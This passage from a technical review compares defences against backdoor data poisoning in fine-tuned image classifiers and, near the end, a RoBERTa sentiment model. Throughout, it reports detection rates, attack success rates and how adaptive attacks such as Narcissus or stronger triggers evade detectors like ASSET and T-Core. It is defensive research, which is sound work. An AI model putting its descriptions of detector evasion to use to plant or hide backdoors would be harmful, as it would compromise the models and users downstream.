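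Pan and colleagues' results for full fine-tuning complicate Zhang and colleagues' explanation. With 20% of the data poisoned by BadNets, activation clustering detected 89.1% of the poisoned pictures in a network trained from scratch, but only 21.6% after full fine-tuning of a pre-trained one. Pan and colleagues also plotted the features and saw more overlap between clean and poisoned pictures in the fine-tuned network. They attributed this to what the network had learned in pre-training. So training every layer does not reliably restore the separation, and freezing the encoder may explain only part of why it is lost.

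The same test shows that an attack needs little poison, so a detector that misses one poisoned picture in twenty may give no protection. Confusion training found 94.6% of the BadNets poison after full fine-tuning, but the attack still succeeded 93.2% of the time. Roughly 49 poisoned pictures had gone undetected in a fine-tuning set of about 4,500.

Some attacks defeat these detectors even when the defender has unlimited compute. *Narcissus*, an attack that leaves labels unchanged and adds faint noise to as few as 25 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, completely evaded confusion training in a network that Pan and colleagues trained from scratch. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2022) presents attacks that deliberately remove the separation between clean and poisoned features. The attacker adds some pictures that carry the trigger but keep their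 correct labels, and applies the trigger differently in training than at test time. The network then can't treat the trigger as a simple shortcut, and the features of the poisoned pictures become more varied. Head-only tuning blurs the separation in a similar way without any effort from the attacker.

### ASSET and the price of a separate detector

ASSET, the method that Pan and colleagues propose, is the one detector in the table that kept working when only the last layer was trained. It uses a separate detector network and a set of clean pictures, which don't need labels. Each round has two opposing steps. First, the defender trains the detector to give flat outputs on the clean pictures. If $f_i$ is the detector's raw score for class $i$, $\bar f$ is the average score and there are $k$ classes, this step minimises the variance

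$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(f_i - \bar f\right)^2$$

The defender first trains the detector on clean pictures, then raises its loss on pictures from the suspect dataset. For clean pictures in that dataset, the two steps roughly cancel out, because the first step trained the detector on similar ones. Nothing offsets the second step for poisoned pictures, so they end up with a high loss.

If few pictures are poisoned, the second step acts almost entirely on clean ones and the cancellation fails. Pan and colleagues therefore add an inner loop, in which a small two-layer network uses the features of a model already trained on the suspect data to pick out the most suspicious pictures in each batch. Only those go through the second step. To set the final threshold, the defender discards the half of the data with the highest loss, fits a bell curve to the rest, and flags every picture in the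 full dataset that falls far outside it. This works if less than half of the data is poisoned.

When only the classifier's last layer was trained, ASSET found 99.2% of the Blended poison and wrongly flagged 0.10% of the clean pictures. The attack success rate fell from 93.9% to 16.2%. Zhang and colleagues also gave ASSET 1,000 clean pictures, but it found 22.88% of the Blended poison and 32.16% of the BadNets poison.

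The most likely reason for the difference is how much of its network each group let ASSET train. Zhang and colleagues note that ASSET needs an additional full network, and they blame its failure on a "narrow optimization space", which suggests that they limited its training to a head. The amount of poison also differed, at 20% of the data in one paper and 2.5% in the other. That seems a weaker explanation, because ASSET missed only 2 of 500 Blended pictures in a network trained from scratch with 1% of the data poisoned. If the first explanation is right, the user's classifier can stay frozen as long as ASSET's detector is not.

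Whether a user has enough compute for this depends on the network. The memory figures given earlier imply that an ordinary workstation can handle a second ResNet-18, so the small firm could probably run ASSET in full. The detector doesn't have to share the encoder's design, so a small detector might screen the data for a much larger model, although the published tests use networks of modest size. The clean pictures are harder to obtain. Pan and colleagues took theirs from the CIFAR-10 test set, but a firm that collects its own pictures has no ready-made clean set.

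Pan and colleagues also tested ASSET against a simulated attacker who knows the detector's design, the dataset and the clean pictures, and who adjusts each poisoned picture to keep its loss low. For BadNets attacks on a network trained from scratch, the share of poisoned pictures that ASSET found fell from 99.5% to 60.6%, and the attack succeeded 58.3% of the time after filtering. Training the model to unlearn the flagged pictures cut the success rate to 3.21% but lowered clean accuracy by about five points. The adjustments mostly failed when the attacker had to guess the detector's architecture.

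### Is poison learned faster?

Poison suppression methods train on the suspect data while trying to stop a backdoor from forming. A user who trains only a head cannot use some of these methods. DBD, for example, starts by retraining the entire encoder without labels. Others monitor nonlinear layers inside the network for signs of a backdoor, but head-only tuning never changes those layers.

Two methods can be adapted, and both assume that a network learns a trigger faster than it learns ordinary content. A small square that always appears with the label "bird" is easier to learn than the full appearance of a bird. Anti-Backdoor Learning isolates the training pictures whose loss falls fastest, then trains the model to get those pictures wrong. The causality-inspired backdoor defence first trains a model for a few passes over the data, which is meant to teach it the trigger and little else.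 It then trains a second model while minimising the mutual information between the two models' features, which measures how much knowing one set of features helps to predict the other.

Zhang and colleagues plotted the average loss on poisoned and clean pictures during the first passes over the training data. In a network trained from scratch, the loss on poisoned pictures fell faster. With a clean frozen encoder, both losses fell quickly, but the loss on BadNets pictures fell only about as fast as the loss on clean ones, and the loss on Blended pictures fell more slowly. This is probably because the encoder already supplies features that distinguish traffic signs or animals, so the head has little left to learn about them, whereas pre-training has not prepared the network for the trigger.

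Anti-Backdoor Learning then isolates the wrong pictures. The table shows its results on GTSRB with BadNets poison. The column for random choice shows how many of the dataset's 562 poisoned pictures a random sample of the same size would contain.

| Share isolated | Pictures isolated | Poisoned among them | Expected by random choice | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
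| No defence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 77.51 | 91.12 |
| 1% | 392 | 0 | 6 | 46.70 | 64.92 |
| 5% | 1,960 | 0 | 28 | 38.30 | 61.78 |
| 10% | 3,920 | 36 | 56 | 27.90 | 72.45 |
| 15% | 5,881 | 147 | 84 | 17.50 | 83.70 |
| 20% | 7,841 | 146 | 112 | 14.26 | 68.12 |

At the three smallest settings, the method picked out less poisoned data than a random draw would have. Unlearning 392 clean pictures lowered clean accuracy by 31 points, because the head uses the same few weights to classify every other picture of a traffic sign. The attack success rate also fell, but the model was useless because it misclassified most ordinary inputs.

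The assumption is more accurate when the attacker has put the same trigger in the encoder and the dataset. The model then learned the poisoned pictures faster, at least in the first passes, and with the BadEncoder attack the 1,960 isolated pictures included 401 of about 525 poisoned ones. But the attack still succeeded 97.96% of the time after unlearning, and clean accuracy fell from 78.10% to 42.05%. The attack failed completely once the share of pictures isolated reached 15%, but clean accuracy was then 17.51%.

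The causality-inspired defence does less damage but doesn't stop the attack either. When the first model was trained for nine passes, the BadNets success rate fell from 96.36% to 77.48%, and clean accuracy fell from 79.15% to 61.46%. With longer training, the first model learns more about real traffic signs, and the second model then has to avoid that knowledge too. The defence worked best against BadEncoder with the same trigger in the encoder and the dataset. Seven passes cut the attack success rate from 99.71% to 0.19%, but clean accuracy fell to 54.04%.

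Pan and colleagues got somewhat better results by using Anti-Backdoor Learning's loss signal only to decide which pictures to delete. With the last layer trained, this method flagged 49.3% of the Blended poison and 25.2% of the clean pictures, about twice as good as chance. Against the hidden trigger attack, it found 61.2% of the poison and cut the attack's success rate from 56.4% to 14.2%. So the speed of learning still helps somewhat to identify poison under head-only tuning, though how much depends on the attack. Deleting a clean picture by mistake also does far less harm than training the model to get it wrong.

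### Pruning without any clean data

Poison removal tries to take the backdoor out of a finished model. Channel Lipschitz pruning, one such method, is attractive to a user with little compute because it needs no data or training. It uses only the weights of the channels, which are the filters in a convolutional layer.

If someone knew the trigger $T$, they could measure how much each channel reacts to it. Write $a_k(x)$ for the output of channel $k$ on picture $x$. The trigger-activated change is

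$$\text{TAC}_k(x) = \lVert a_k(x) - a_k(T(x)) \rVert_2$$

A large value marks a channel that the backdoor uses. The defender doesn't know $T$, so the method substitutes a quantity that it can compute from the weights alone, the spectral norm $\sigma_k$. This is the most by which the channel can magnify any change in its input. In each layer, the method removes every channel for which

$$\sigma_k > \mu + u\,s$$

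where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the spectral norms in that layer, and $u$ is a number that the defender chooses. A smaller $u$ removes more channels.

Zhang and colleagues tried every value of $u$ from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1. They applied the method only to the part of the model they knew was poisoned, an advantage no real user has. Even so, no value gave both a low attack success rate and high clean accuracy, because the two dropped almost together as $u$ fell.

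The spectral norm measures how strongly a channel could react to some input, which may have little to do with how strongly it reacts to the trigger. In a network trained from scratch on BadNets poison, the two rose together. In an encoder poisoned by the DRUPE attack, Zhang and colleagues found no dependable relationship between them, and the trigger's effect was spread over many channels. Suppose a layer's spectral norms have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and a backdoor channel has a norm of 0.9. Setting $u$ to 1 removes channels above 1.2, and setting it to 0 removes those above 1.0. Both settings remove useful channels but keep the backdoor channel.

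This failure has a different cause from the others. The attacker decided how to write the backdoor into the encoder before the user downloaded it, so more compute for fine-tuning wouldn't make the spectral norm more informative. The evidence is weaker when only the head is poisoned, because the original method works only on convolutional layers and Zhang and colleagues had to extend it to the head's linear layers.

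### Removal with a supply of clean data

The last two methods use a large amount of trusted data, which should make the task much easier. FT-SAM fine-tunes the poisoned model on clean pictures using sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that still work well when changed slightly. I-BAU searches for a pattern that makes the model fail on many pictures at once, trains the model to ignore it, and repeats. Zhang and colleagues applied both methods to a poisoned GTSRB head on a clean encoder, giving them 10% to 50% of the clean training set.

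With 10% of the clean data, or about 3,900 pictures, FT-SAM cut the BadNets success rate from 95.02% to 20.61%, but clean accuracy fell from 81.79% to 21.88%. Against Blended, using half of the clean data instead of a tenth raised FT-SAM's clean accuracy only from 22.24% to 27.58%. I-BAU reduced Blended's success rates to below 1%, but its clean accuracy stayed between 15% and 18%. Neither defence was reliable against SIG, an attack that leaves labels unchanged. SIG still succeeded 51.68% of the time after FT-SAM with 10% of the clean data.

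Zhang and colleagues conclude that clean and backdoor features are so entangled in a head-only model that removing one destroys the other. This is hard to accept as the full explanation, because fine-tuning on thousands of correctly labelled pictures shouldn't normally reduce a classifier's clean accuracy from 82% to 22%. The frozen features aren't the obstacle either, because the training method that Zhang and colleagues propose also trains only the head, and it kept clean accuracy at 78.65% with the same encoder and the same 10% of clean data. The learning rates and other settings of FT-SAM and I-BAU were developed for whole networks and may not suit three small layers.

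A user with 3,900 clean pictures and a clean encoder could discard the poisoned head and train a new one on the stored features of those pictures, without using any poisoned ones. If the new head reached about 78%, the failure of FT-SAM and I-BAU would be due to how they were run, and the user wouldn't need either. The published comparison doesn't include this control.

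## Training only on data and channels judged clean

The small firm doesn't know which of its 50,000 pictures are clean, but most are, so it could try to pick out some clean ones and train only on those. Zhang and colleagues based their defence, Trusted Core Bootstrapping (T-Core), on this idea. Finding a few hundred clean pictures is easier than finding every poisoned one, because the defender can reject any picture that looks doubtful, whereas missing 50 poisoned pictures can leave the backdoor working. T-Core uses those few hundred to find more, and then to decide which parts of the encoder to keep.

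For example, the "bird" class in the earlier attack has 6,250 pictures, 1,250 of them poisoned. One poisoned picture shows a dog with the attacker's square in the corner and is labelled "bird". Another picture in the class is an ordinary photograph of a sparrow.

### Sifting 1% of each class

The defender first trains the head on the whole suspect dataset, so the head also learns any backdoor in the data. The defender then records each picture's features at the encoder's output and at each of the first two layers of the head, and uses two rules to choose which pictures to trust.

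The majority rule runs DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups nearby data points, on one class at a time. A picture passes only if it falls in the largest group at all three points. This assumes that fewer than half of the pictures in a class are poisoned.

The consistency rule looks at each remaining picture's 50 nearest neighbours at each point. If $N_l(x)$ is the set of neighbours of picture $x$ at point $l$, and $\mathcal{D}_k$ is the set of pictures with the same label as $x$, the picture's score is

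$$c(x) = \left|\,N_1(x) \cap N_2(x) \cap N_3(x) \cap \mathcal{D}_k\,\right|$$

The 1% of each class with the highest scores become the seed. For "bird", that is 62 pictures.

A clean encoder places the dog among other dogs. If 45 of its 50 nearest neighbours there are labelled "dog", its score can't exceed 5, however closely the head later groups it with birds. The sparrow might have the same 20 "bird" neighbours at all three points, which is a fairly high score but probably not in the top 1%, and leaving it out does no harm at this stage.

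If the encoder already contains a backdoor for the same trigger, it may place all the pictures with the square close together. The dog picture could then score highly because its neighbours are also poisoned. Only the majority rule can then reject it, and only if the poisoned pictures form a separate, smaller group.

### Expanding the seed

The next step uses confusion training to find clean pictures instead of poisoned ones. A low loss had failed to single out the poison, but Zhang and colleagues found that the pictures with the *highest* loss were all clean under each of the seven dataset attacks they used. The joint loss is the one given earlier, but the seed now supplies the clean pictures with random labels, and the suspect data is whatever the defender hasn't yet accepted.

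Training on seed birds labelled "truck" or "frog" weakens the link between feathers and "bird", so the network misclassifies the sparrow, and the sparrow's loss is high. The dog's loss stays low because the network still links the square to "bird". The defender adds the 5% of remaining pictures with the highest loss to the trusted subset, starts again with a new head, and repeats. Two rounds increase the trusted subset from 1% of the data to just over 10%. The paper gives the target size as 10% in one place and 20% in another.

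### Separating trusted from untrusted channels

T-Core then turns to the encoder. Each convolutional layer contains many channels, and a normalisation layer after it rescales and shifts each channel's output. These scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the encoder's weights. The defender changes only them, to make the classifier *worse* on the suspect dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\max_{\theta_{\text{norm}}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\left[\,\ell\big(f(g(x;\theta)),\,y\big)\,\right]$$

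where $g$ is the encoder, $\theta$ its weights, $\theta_{\text{norm}}$ the part of them in the normalisation layers and $f$ the head. This unlearning stops when training accuracy falls below 20%.

The defender then gives each channel a mask, a multiplier between 0 and 1 that starts at 1. With the damaged weights $\hat\theta$ held fixed, training adjusts only the masks $m$, to restore accuracy on the trusted subset $\mathcal{D}_{\text{sub}}$:

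$$\min_{0 \le m \le 1}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{sub}}}\left[\,\ell\big(f(g(x;\,m\odot\hat\theta)),\,y\big)\,\right]$$

After 120 passes over the subset, the defender treats the 10% of channels with the lowest mask values in each layer as untrusted. The defender then returns to the original, undamaged encoder and replaces those channels' weights with random values.

The sparrow picture is now in the trusted subset, so recovery favours channels that respond to feathers. The dog picture isn't, so recovery doesn't reward a channel that responds only to the square. But a channel that never reacts to clean pictures would get no gradient, and its mask would stay at 1. The filter therefore probably depends on the unlearning step, which may make backdoor channels interfere with ordinary pictures. The defender also has to apply the 10% cut to a clean encoder, because they can't tell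 it from a backdoored one.

### Growing the clean pool

The defender now trains a new head and the replaced channels on the trusted subset, leaving the other 90% of the channels unchanged. Almost all the pictures used to train this model are clean, so a *low* loss now suggests that a picture is clean. In each of ten rounds, the defender adds to the subset the 2% of pictures in each class with the lowest loss. In each of another ten rounds, the defender adds the 2% with the lowest loss regardless of class, which makes it easier to avoid the attacker's target class. The model classifies the dog as a dog, so the label "bird" gives the picture a high loss and keeps it out of the subset.

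Eventually the leftover pictures are either poisoned or clean but difficult, such as a blurred bird, and both kinds have a high loss. The defender trains a temporary copy of the model on the leftovers for one pass and compares each picture's loss before and after. The poisoned dog's loss should fall sharply, and more than the blurred bird's, because hundreds of the leftovers share the dog's square and label. The defender adds the 5% of pictures whose loss fell least to the pool, and repeats the process until the pool holds 90% of the dataset. The dog should be in the remaining 10%, which T-Core never uses.

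This last selection step comes from an earlier defence called Adaptively Splitting Dataset, which Abbasi and colleagues describe as a follow-up to Anti-Backdoor Learning. Both defences assume that a network learns poison quickly, which Zhang and colleagues had found unreliable for head-only tuning. The assumption is more likely to hold here because the comparison is only with difficult clean pictures and part of the encoder is also learning.

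### How clean the chosen pictures are

Zhang and colleagues tested the sifting step on five datasets, with nine attacks and five poisoning rates, from 10% to 30% of the target class. The seed contained no poison in 212 of the 225 settings. Most of the exceptions were on SVHN, a set of 73,257 photographs of house numbers in which stray digits often appear beside the main one. With the SIG attack on SVHN at the usual rate of 20%, six of the seed pictures were poisoned.

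Existing detectors did worse when they had to choose the same number of pictures. On traffic signs poisoned with BadNets, SCALE-UP, a method for screening inputs, chose 28 pictures from the target class as the most trustworthy, and all 28 were poisoned. META-SIFT, an earlier method for finding clean data that had been tested on networks trained from scratch, also let poisoned data through in many of the new settings.

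The expansion step works well while the trusted subset is small. At 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, the subset contained at most two poisoned ones under any of the seven dataset attacks, whereas a random draw of that size would contain about 125. At 10,000 pictures, it contained at most seven. The paper says that contamination stays below 1% even when expansion covers half the dataset, but its own counts are higher. On CIFAR-10, 387 of 25,000 pictures were poisoned under WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the picture. On STL-10, BadNets left 82 poisoned pictures among 2,500, more than the 62 or so that a random half of the dataset would contain. The defender therefore needs to stop expanding early and leave the rest to the later steps.

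### Attack success and clean accuracy

The full method cut the attack success rate to below 10% in almost every test. The clearest exception was a test with two independent attackers, one using DRUPE on the encoder and the other using BadNets on STL-10. The BadNets success rate fell from 75.22% to 10.92%.

Clean accuracy varied much more. The next table covers attacks on the encoder alone. It includes SSL-Distillation, a defence that trains a new "student" encoder to copy the suspect encoder's useful features, in the hope that the backdoor won't carry over. SSL-Distillation and T-Core's channel filter each received 20% of the user's dataset, all of it clean. After filtering, the researchers trained a head and the replaced channels. The last column shows the full T-Core method, which has to find its own clean data. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in per cent.

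| Encoder attack and user's dataset | No defence | SSL-Distillation | Channel filter, clean data supplied | Full T-Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, traffic signs | 80.77 / 99.63 | 69.29 / 1.57 | 90.07 / 0.43 | 90.86 / 3.90 |
| DRUPE, SVHN (CIFAR-10 encoder) | 72.99 / 92.71 | 72.76 / 50.08 | 92.20 / 2.82 | 87.27 / 6.47 |
| BadEncoder, CIFAR-10 | 70.57 / 98.93 | 51.77 / 12.27 | 66.59 / 2.92 | 60.65 / 5.22 |
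| CTRL, CIFAR-10 | 75.31 / 44.90 | 62.35 / 1.65 | 62.42 / 0.74 | 56.66 / 3.07 |
| SSLBackdoor, ImageNet-10 | 82.85 / 36.48 | 70.47 / 3.12 | 85.76 / 2.73 | 72.35 / 0.42 |
| BadEncoder, STL-10 | 76.58 / 98.51 | 54.49 / 3.50 | 76.26 / 0.90 | 55.23 / 4.29 |

(The paper prints the same filter result on SVHN, 92.20 / 2.82, for BadEncoder and DRUPE, so one of the two may be a copying error.)

SSL-Distillation removes most backdoors, but it lowers accuracy by 10 points or more in most of the reported results, and on SVHN it left half of the DRUPE attacks working. It also needs far more training, because the user must fully fine-tune the suspect encoder and then train a second one from scratch. A version that used clean pre-training data, which a downstream user would rarely have, did no better overall.

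The gains on traffic signs and SVHN partly reflect an uneven comparison. The undefended model had a frozen encoder, while T-Core retrained a tenth of the encoder's channels. A user who retrained the same channels without any defence would probably gain accuracy too. When the researchers removed the untrusted channels and trained only the head, accuracy on traffic signs was 63.70%, compared with 80.77% for the undefended model. Filtering alone therefore lowers accuracy considerably, and retraining channels makes up for the loss on some datasets but not others.

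Zhang and colleagues blame the fall on STL-10 on a shortage of data. The dataset has only 5,000 training pictures, and stopping at 90% leaves 4,500, which they say is too few to complete training. The table partly supports this. With clean data supplied, the filtered encoder reached 76.26% on STL-10, so most of the damage must come from the stages that find and grow the clean pool. ImageNet-10, with about 10,000 pictures, shows the same pattern. If the problem is that training ends too soon, a user could keep training on the final pool, but Zhang and colleagues don't test this.

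Scarcity doesn't explain the results on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 images. Under the CTRL attack, accuracy had already fallen by 13 points after filtering. Accuracy on STL-10 rose from 55.23% to 66.24% when the BadEncoder attacker poisoned the user's data as well, which is hard to explain except by variation between runs or different settings. The tables give one value for each setting, so differences of several points may mean little.

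T-Core did better when the encoder was clean. With the Blended attack on CIFAR-10, it cut attack success from 89.12% to 4.43% and raised clean accuracy from 84.84% to 88.09%. A firm that is confident in its encoder might therefore skip the channel filter and keep only the steps that choose the data. The pool-growing stage also works on the head alone. In the traffic-sign test where FT-SAM and I-BAU severely reduced clean accuracy, it lowered clean accuracy by about three points and cut the BadNets success rate to 4.13%.

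### The vision-transformer test

Vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of small patches, have no convolutional channels, so Zhang and colleagues treated each output of a linear layer as a channel. A layer with a 1,536 by 512 weight matrix therefore has 1,536 channels. They ran the unlearning step on the transformer's normalisation layers.

Attack success fell below 6% in all seven tests, which covered poisoned datasets, poisoned encoders and both together. The success rate of BadNets fell from 87.57% to 4.35%, while clean accuracy fell only from 72.17% to 70.94%. Accuracy fell most with a BadEncoder encoder, from 60.33% to 56.46%. These results are good evidence that the method doesn't depend on one architecture. The researchers did not test a large model or a language model.

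### What T-Core saves

T-Core took 1,102.3 seconds, or just over 18 minutes, on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a batch of 128 pictures.

| Stage | Time (seconds) | Peak graphics memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|
| Sifting the seed | 294.4 | 5,312 |
| Expanding the seed | 60.1 | 3,338 |
| Filtering channels | 105.6 | 3,484 |
| Growing the pool and training | 642.2 | 4,794 |

According to the paper's text, memory use stays below 5 GB, but the sifting stage used 5,312 MB. That stage doesn't train the encoder, so storing features and comparing images with one another probably account for the memory use. Processing fewer images at a time might reduce it.

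Zhang and colleagues attribute the low memory use to training only a small part of the encoder. For a ResNet-18, this explains very little of it. Masks and normalisation layers occur throughout the network, including near the input, so the backward pass has to go through the whole encoder and keep its activations. Freezing weights saves only the memory for their gradients and optimiser state. For 11 million weights at 32 bits with Adam, that is about 130 MB, or 4% of what the filtering stage used.

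The final stage has the same difficulty, because the untrusted channels make up a tenth of every layer. The firm can't store the features once and reuse them, since the encoder keeps changing. Training only the head would avoid this, but that version lost 17 points on traffic signs.

This weakens the argument for T-Core on small encoders, because a device that can run T-Core on a ResNet-18 could almost certainly fine-tune the whole network, and so could also run ASSET. The stronger reason to choose T-Core is that it needs no clean data and covers both the encoder and the dataset.

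The saving would be larger for a bigger model, where weights take up more of the memory. For 7 billion weights at 16 bits, training a tenth of them under the earlier recipe would take about 24 GB, compared with 112 GB for training all of them, not counting activations. But T-Core sorts pictures class by class, and a model that writes text has no fixed classes. Its designers list language models and models that combine images with text as open problems. Larger pictures would also slow T-Core down. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, has 49 times as many pixels as one from CIFAR-10.

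### When to stop adding pictures

The user has to decide how much of the dataset to admit to the clean pool. The next table shows results on CIFAR-10 under the Blended attack, with 1,250 poisoned images in the dataset.

| Share of data admitted | Poisoned pictures admitted | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 77.10 | 1.56 |
| 80% | 0 | 80.63 | 2.31 |
| 85% | 5 | 82.26 | 3.71 |
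| 90% | 13 | 87.35 | 5.90 |
| 95% | 88 | 86.62 | 79.38 |
| 97% | 568 | 85.54 | 71.54 |

Going from 90% to 95% admits only 75 more poisoned pictures, but the attack works again. The firm couldn't detect this from anything it can measure, because clean accuracy changes by less than a point. The SIG attack, by contrast, still succeeded only 3.11% of the time at 95%.

The selection rule stopped doing better than random choice once the pool held about 95% of the data. When the pool held 90%, about a quarter of the remaining pictures were poisoned, so choosing the next 2,500 at random would have added around 620 poisoned pictures. The rule added 75. As the pool grew from 95% to 97%, 480 of the 1,000 pictures the rule added were poisoned, about as many as random choice would have added.

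Adding pictures too quickly causes a similar problem. The Blended attack succeeded 44.15% of the time when the defender added 5% of each class per round and then 10% of the whole dataset, rather than 2% of each.

The right stopping point depends on how much of the data is poisoned, which the firm doesn't know. Suppose the dataset has two classes of 25,000 pictures each, and the attacker relabels pictures from one class until they make up 20% of the other, the usual share in these tests. That takes 6,250 pictures, or 12.5% of the dataset. A pool with 90% of the data leaves out only 5,000 pictures, so it must contain at least 1,250 poisoned ones. A cautious user with few classes should therefore stop well before 90% and accept lower accuracy.

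### An attacker who knows the method

Zhang and colleagues also tested T-Core against an attacker who knows the sifting rules and has the encoder and the dataset. The attacker designs the trigger so that poisoned pictures pass as typical members of the target class. The trigger's strength is the most it can change any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Largest change to a pixel | Poisoned pictures in the seed | Attack success, no defence (%) | Attack success, T-Core (%) |
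|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 83.71 | 5.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 96.08 | 13.42 |
| 12 | 4 | 96.51 | 21.49 |
| 16 | 38 | 96.75 | 92.52 |

At the largest change, 16 out of 255, T-Core gives almost no protection. If the seed for the target class had the usual 62 or so pictures, more than half of them were poisoned, and every later stage built on them. Clean accuracy was still 81.42%, so the user would again not notice the failure. The designers describe T-Core as resilient to moderate changes, which is fair for changes of 4 and 8. But a change of 16 isn't large either, and someone glancing through thousands of small pictures might well miss it. This attacker does need more knowledge than the one in the main tests.

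### Other ways to choose the clean data

*PAD-FT* (Xu, Gu and Sakurai, 2024) needs no separate clean set. It starts from a model that has already learned the backdoor and treats the lowest-loss images in each class as clean, 2,500 in all. It uses these images to cap the activations in each layer, because triggers often produce unusually large ones, and then fine-tunes only the last layer.

On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data poisoned, PAD-FT cut the success rate of the BadNets attack from 93.79% to 6.62%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.82% to 85.34%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it cut the Blended attack's success rate to almost zero, but clean accuracy fell from 69.43% to 50.56%.

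PAD-FT treats the pictures with the lowest loss as clean, which is puzzling because Anti-Backdoor Learning treats the pictures whose loss falls fastest as poisoned. Clean and poisoned pictures should both have a low loss in a model that has thoroughly learned the backdoor. Xu and colleagues don't report how many of their 2,500 pictures were poisoned. But their activation limits alone worked about as well as those in an earlier method that used genuinely clean pictures, with success rates for the BadNets attack of 28.13% and 28.07%. The limits may therefore still work when some of the data used to set them is poisoned.

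Xu and colleagues call PAD-FT lightweight but give no figures for time or memory. Setting activation limits in the early layers requires a backward pass through most of the network, as do T-Core's masks. Xu and colleagues tested networks that had learned the backdoor throughout their layers. If the backdoor is only in a small head on a clean encoder, the encoder's activations may not be unusually large, in which case the limits would do little.

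Interleaved ensemble unlearning instead uses a second, much smaller model to detect poisoned data. *Using Interleaved Ensemble Unlearning to Keep Backdoors at Bay* (Li, 2024) builds this model by fine-tuning the first layer of a pre-trained vision transformer on the suspect data. A model this shallow can learn a trigger but not much about ordinary pictures, so it should be confident mainly about poisoned ones. If its confidence in a picture reaches 95%, the main transformer unlearns that picture; otherwise, the main transformer learns from it as usual. All the main model's weights are trainable, so this isn't a defence for someone who can train only a head.

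On CIFAR-10, the average success rate across 11 attacks fell from 99.58% to 0.17%, while clean accuracy fell only from 97.43% to 97.23%. The method tolerates some errors by the small model, which missed 5% of the poisoned pictures and wrongly flagged 5.62% of the clean ones in the BadNets attack.

The method works less well when clean pictures are easy to learn or the trigger is hard to learn. On traffic signs, attacks succeeded 12.01% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by ten points. ISSBA, an attack whose faint trigger differs from picture to picture, still succeeded every time on the signs because the small model learned clean signs almost as readily as poisoned ones. On CIFAR-10, WaNet still succeeded 26.01% of the time. The small model's size also matters. With two layers instead of one and the same 95% threshold, it gave too many clean pictures high confidence scores, and clean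 accuracy under BadNets dropped from 98.19% to 56.09%, though a stricter threshold restored it.

Li reports graphics memory use of up to 20 GB, about four times T-Core's peak, but the two figures aren't comparable because Li used a larger model and 224-by-224-pixel images. I-BAU needed 39 GB in the same tests but kept an average clean accuracy of 94.05% on CIFAR-10, which adds to the suspicion that its drop to below 20% under head-only tuning came from how it was adapted.

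*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses CLIP, an external model, to split the suspect dataset into clean and triggered parts, then retrains on the clean part and unlearns the triggered one. In its tests, older defences that normally need clean data sometimes did better with the part judged clean than with a genuinely clean 5% of the dataset. CLIP needs no training, which helps a user with little compute, and the poison in the dataset can't affect it. But the user has to trust the copy of CLIP, and CLIP has to recognise the classes in the dataset, which is less likely for specialised images such as medical scans.

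*DEFUSE* (2026) also relies on public models, including the image generator Stable Diffusion, but it leaves the suspect encoder unchanged. It reconstructs a picture from the encoder's features and checks whether the meaning has changed. For the dog with the square, a backdoored encoder would supply the features of a bird, so the reconstruction should no longer show a dog. The method needs neither the encoder's training data nor any knowledge of the attack, but the user must run an image generator as well as the encoder.

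## Restricting what fine-tuning can change

T-Core and similar defences protect a model by selecting its training data. An approach that needs less compute keeps the whole suspect dataset and limits how much training can change the model. It relies on a pre-trained model learning the main task before it learns the trigger. If training stops between those two points, the model should perform the main task without responding to the trigger.

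Suppose a firm fine-tunes a language model to sort customer reviews into positive and negative, and 100 of its 5,000 reviews are poisoned. With batches of 32, about half the batches contain no poisoned reviews, but the model learns the ordinary task from every batch. Pre-training also makes the ordinary task easier to learn, as it did with the clean frozen encoder, because the model already has features for praise and complaint.

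### Three ways to hold training back

*Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) tested three ways to restrict the fine-tuning of RoBERTa-base: reducing the model's capacity to change, training for fewer epochs (passes over the data) and lowering the learning rate.

They found that ordinary LoRA did not stop the attacks under normal settings, and blamed the fact that LoRA limits the rank of each weight matrix separately. They therefore put all the adapter weights into one long list $v$ and generated it with a small network:

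$$v = P_2\,\sigma(P_1 e)$$

Here $e$ is a short list of numbers, $P_1$ reduces it to a bottleneck of $d$ numbers, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, and $P_2$ expands the result into all the adapter weights. Training adjusts $e$, $P_1$ and $P_2$.

Their main test used SST-2, a set of film reviews, with nonsense words such as "cf" as the trigger. Shrinking the bottleneck from 32 to 4 cut the attack success rate from 97.15% to 8.11%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.51% to 93.68%. That 8% is close to the rate expected from an unpoisoned model, because a model with 94% accuracy mislabels about 6% of reviews even without an attack.

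The bottleneck probably doesn't work by reducing capacity. $P_2$ has $d$ weights for every adapter weight, so the method trains more numbers than ordinary LoRA does, and even with $d = 1$, $P_2$ can produce any list of adapter weights. The bottleneck may instead slow training down, which would make it an indirect way of lowering the learning rate. Each adapter weight is a sum of $d$ terms, and Adam moves every trained weight by a roughly similar amount per step, so fewer terms mean smaller steps. With 35 million adapter weights and $d = 4$, $P_2$ would also need about 2.2 GB of memory at 16 bytes per weight, compared with 0.56 GB for the adapters alone. The other two restrictions need no extra memory, and training for one epoch instead of ten cuts training time by 90%.

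Triggers that change more of the text were harder to suppress. The next table shows results on SST-2 at the loosest and strictest settings for two such attacks, one that inserts a fixed sentence and one that rewrites the review in a biblical style. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in per cent.

| Setting | Inserted sentence | Biblical style |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck of 32 | 94.56 / 100.00 | 94.67 / 85.96 |
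| Bottleneck of 1 | 92.81 / 42.21 | 91.43 / 60.86 |
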